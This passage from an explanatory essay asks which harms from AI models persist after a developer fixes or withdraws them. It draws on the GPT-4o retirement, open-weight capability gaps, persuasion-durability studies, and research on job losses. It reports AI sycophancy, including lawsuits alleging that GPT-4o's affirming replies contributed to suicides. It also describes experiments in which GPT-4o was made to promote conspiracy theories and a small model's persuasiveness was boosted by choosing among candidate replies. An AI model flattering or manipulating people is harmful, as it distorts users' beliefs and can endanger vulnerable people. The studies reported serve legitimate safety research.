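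Users also resisted the second removal. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model (Small, 2026), and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users preparing their own replacements. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. In October 2026, a campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

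The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show how common such attachment was. Many of the protesters also objected to losing a choice they had paid for, which has little to do with dependence. But the response to GPT-4o's removal confirms that users may resist losing a model they enjoy, even if it hasn't persuaded them to defend it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's argument that attachment is a safety problem in itself, because attached users may oppose a model's withdrawal.

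Withdrawing a model may also hurt the people the withdrawal is meant to protect. Someone with few friends who talks to the model every night loses a source of comfort on a date the company picks, and nobody has measured how such people fared afterward. The number of people who rely on a model this way probably grows the longer it stays in use, which is a good reason to look for emotional reliance early.

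### Weights that anyone can download

A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights. It can publish a safer version, but people who have the old one can keep running and sharing it. If OpenAI agreed to the campaigner's proposal, it would permanently give up the power it used in February to withdraw the model.

A company that keeps its weights private can't keep an ability out of open-weight models for long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each leading open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks and found when a public closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026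 at four months.

These indexes measure capability, so they matter most for deliberate manipulation, where a campaigner supplies the bad intent and needs a capable model. The model may not have to be recent. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's effect on political opinions from about 6 percentage points to 9, roughly level with that of the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

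A gap of three or four months hardly matters for a slow harm. Evidence such as the payroll study of young workers takes years to arrive, and by then anyone can download a model more capable than the one that started the change.

Open weights are probably a smaller obstacle to fixing sycophancy. Most people use a chatbot as the company provides it, so a fix reaches nearly all of them automatically. People who run an old, flattering model themselves may be the most attached to it, but there are probably few of them.

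### Whether changed minds change back

Fixing a model stops new bad replies, but it doesn't by itself change what people already believe. Researchers have studied how long AI persuasion lasts by asking people for their opinions again weeks or months later.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. People in Britain discussed a political issue with an AI model that argued for one side, and this moved their opinions by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. The researchers questioned 2,782 participants from these experiments again five to ten months later, typically after ten. The AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of the original. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't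 distinguish from zero.

More of the effect remained in studies with shorter follow-ups. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after one month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* describes an experiment in which conversations raised support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points, and about a third of that increase remained a month later.

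The fading therefore seems to slow down. If an effect shrank to 39% of its size every month, the share left after ten months would be:

0.39¹⁰ ≈ 0.00008

That is less than 0.01%, while the actual figure was 14%. The studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of a change in opinion can last a long time.

Changes in belief about conspiracy theories have proved much more durable. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 Turbo argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. In the first of their two main experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group (interval 13.8 to 19.7). Two months later, average belief had changed by only 0.03 points since the end of the conversation (interval −2.24 to 2.31), so almost the whole effect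 remained. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

The lasting change in that experiment was a good one, since the model was correcting a mistake. It is less clear how long people keep a false belief that a model has given them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told a version of GPT-4o without safeguards to argue for a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Participants' belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points (interval 12.2 to 15.1). The researchers then told participants about the deception, and an AI rebutted each false claim in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started.

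This is encouraging because it shows people can recover from being misled. But the researchers knew exactly whom the model had misled and what it had told them, and they corrected the false beliefs straight away. A company that discovers a manipulative model months later would have to find the people affected and persuade them to have another conversation. The researchers also corrected everyone, for ethical reasons, so the experiment can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without correction.

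Correcting one belief may do little for others. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) had AI talk with participants to debunk conspiracy theories about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, then asked the same participants about a later mass shooting. The earlier conversation made no detectable difference to their beliefs about the shooting (−0.46 points, interval −3.30 to 2.37). But a similar follow-up after an attempt to kill Donald Trump found an effect on beliefs about a second attempt.

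Actions people take while they are persuaded remain after the opinion fades. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity still had the first gift. Similarly, if a manipulative model changes votes in the last week of a campaign, those votes still count even if most of the voters return to their earlier views by the following summer.

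Most of this evidence concerns one or a few conversations. A regular user may hear the same view every week, before the effect of the previous conversation has worn off. Fixing the model would end the repetition, and most of the shift in political opinion should fade over the following months, though nobody has tested this with long-term users.

Developers can test before release how long some effects last. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI surveyed people again a week after conversations meant to influence which party they preferred, and found an effect of only 0.8%. A model whose effects lasted longer would need a stricter test, because more of the damage would remain after monitoring detected it.

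### What earlier layoffs did to earnings

The best evidence on how long job losses hurt workers comes from layoffs unrelated to AI. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the early and mid-1980s, when their employers were in trouble. Five years later, these workers were still earning about 25% less than they otherwise would have.

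Workers lose more when they are laid off in a weak economy. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used US Social Security records to add up men's lost earnings over the 20 years after a mass layoff, giving less weight to later years. On average, the men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if unemployment was below 6% when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For someone who had earned $60,000 a year, that is $84,000 or $168,000. A few extra months of unemployment benefit would replace only a small part of either loss.

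These workers had years of experience with one employer, but in the US payroll study, any effect of AI falls on young people whom firms never hire. Graduates who start work in a recession are a closer comparison. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that a typical recession in Canada cut new graduates' earnings by about 9% at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten.

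AI could be better or worse for young workers than a recession. Firms start hiring juniors again when a recession ends, but they may not if a model keeps doing the junior work. But a 23-year-old can retrain for another occupation more easily than someone with 20 years in the same job. Either way, people don't get back the money they lost in the meantime.

### Who can act and who wants to

A developer has a lot of control over how its own model behaves, and some fixes are simple. In the experiments where AI promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues also told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This reduced the rise in belief by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, and left the model about as good at debunking. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. A company can include the accuracy instruction for every user of its chatbot, although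 someone running an open model can leave it out.

The developer's incentives are less reliable. Lawsuits and bad publicity push it to fix a sycophantic model, but users tend to like flattery, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o when paying customers complained. It permanently retired the model only after nearly everyone had moved to another one, when it would lose few customers. So the case doesn't show whether a company would withdraw a harmful model that a large share of its customers still preferred.

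No developer can reverse job losses, whatever its incentives, because employers can switch to a competitor's model. If all the companies withdrew their models, employers could still run an open-weight model a few months behind them. Even if every model disappeared, a firm that had reorganised its work around fewer junior staff would still have to decide to hire more of them, and some of the people it had turned away would have settled into other careers.

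Governments can support people who lose jobs to AI, subsidise hiring or pay for retraining. These measures compensate for the harm or create new jobs, and none requires changing a model.

### What a fix stops and what it leaves behind

Some harms stop when the developer fixes the model. Flattering replies are the clearest case, since OpenAI has shown that it can remove most of them from a hosted chatbot in days. Manipulation by a hosted model also stops this way, and there is fairly good evidence that most of its effect on political opinions then fades. There is much weaker evidence that false beliefs fade, and they might last as long as the corrections did.

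Other harms remain after the company fixes the model, such as when a user has broken with a friend on a chatbot's advice. The worst possible cases are deaths. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, reports eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises. These are allegations, and the number of suits is weak evidence of how common such harm is. But they are enough to show that part of the harm from sycophancy may be permanent, even though the behaviour is easy to change. Manipulation that leads to a vote or a ruined investment may also do permanent harm. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the harm from sycophancy or manipulation is permanent.

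There are also harms that no change to one model would stop. It is fairly certain that job losses are among them, as long as employers can buy or download a substitute model. The size and duration of the losses are much less certain, because the long-run evidence comes from job losses with other causes.

Homogenization is probably hard to undo too, at least where models from different companies give similar answers. One developer can make its own model's answers more varied, but this helps only the people who use that model. Even if every developer did the same, opinions might not spread out again. The persuasion studies suggest that individuals drift back toward their old views after a conversation, but this may be partly due to the influence of people around them who hadn't talked to the AI. That influence may be much weaker if a whole population has moved in the same direction.
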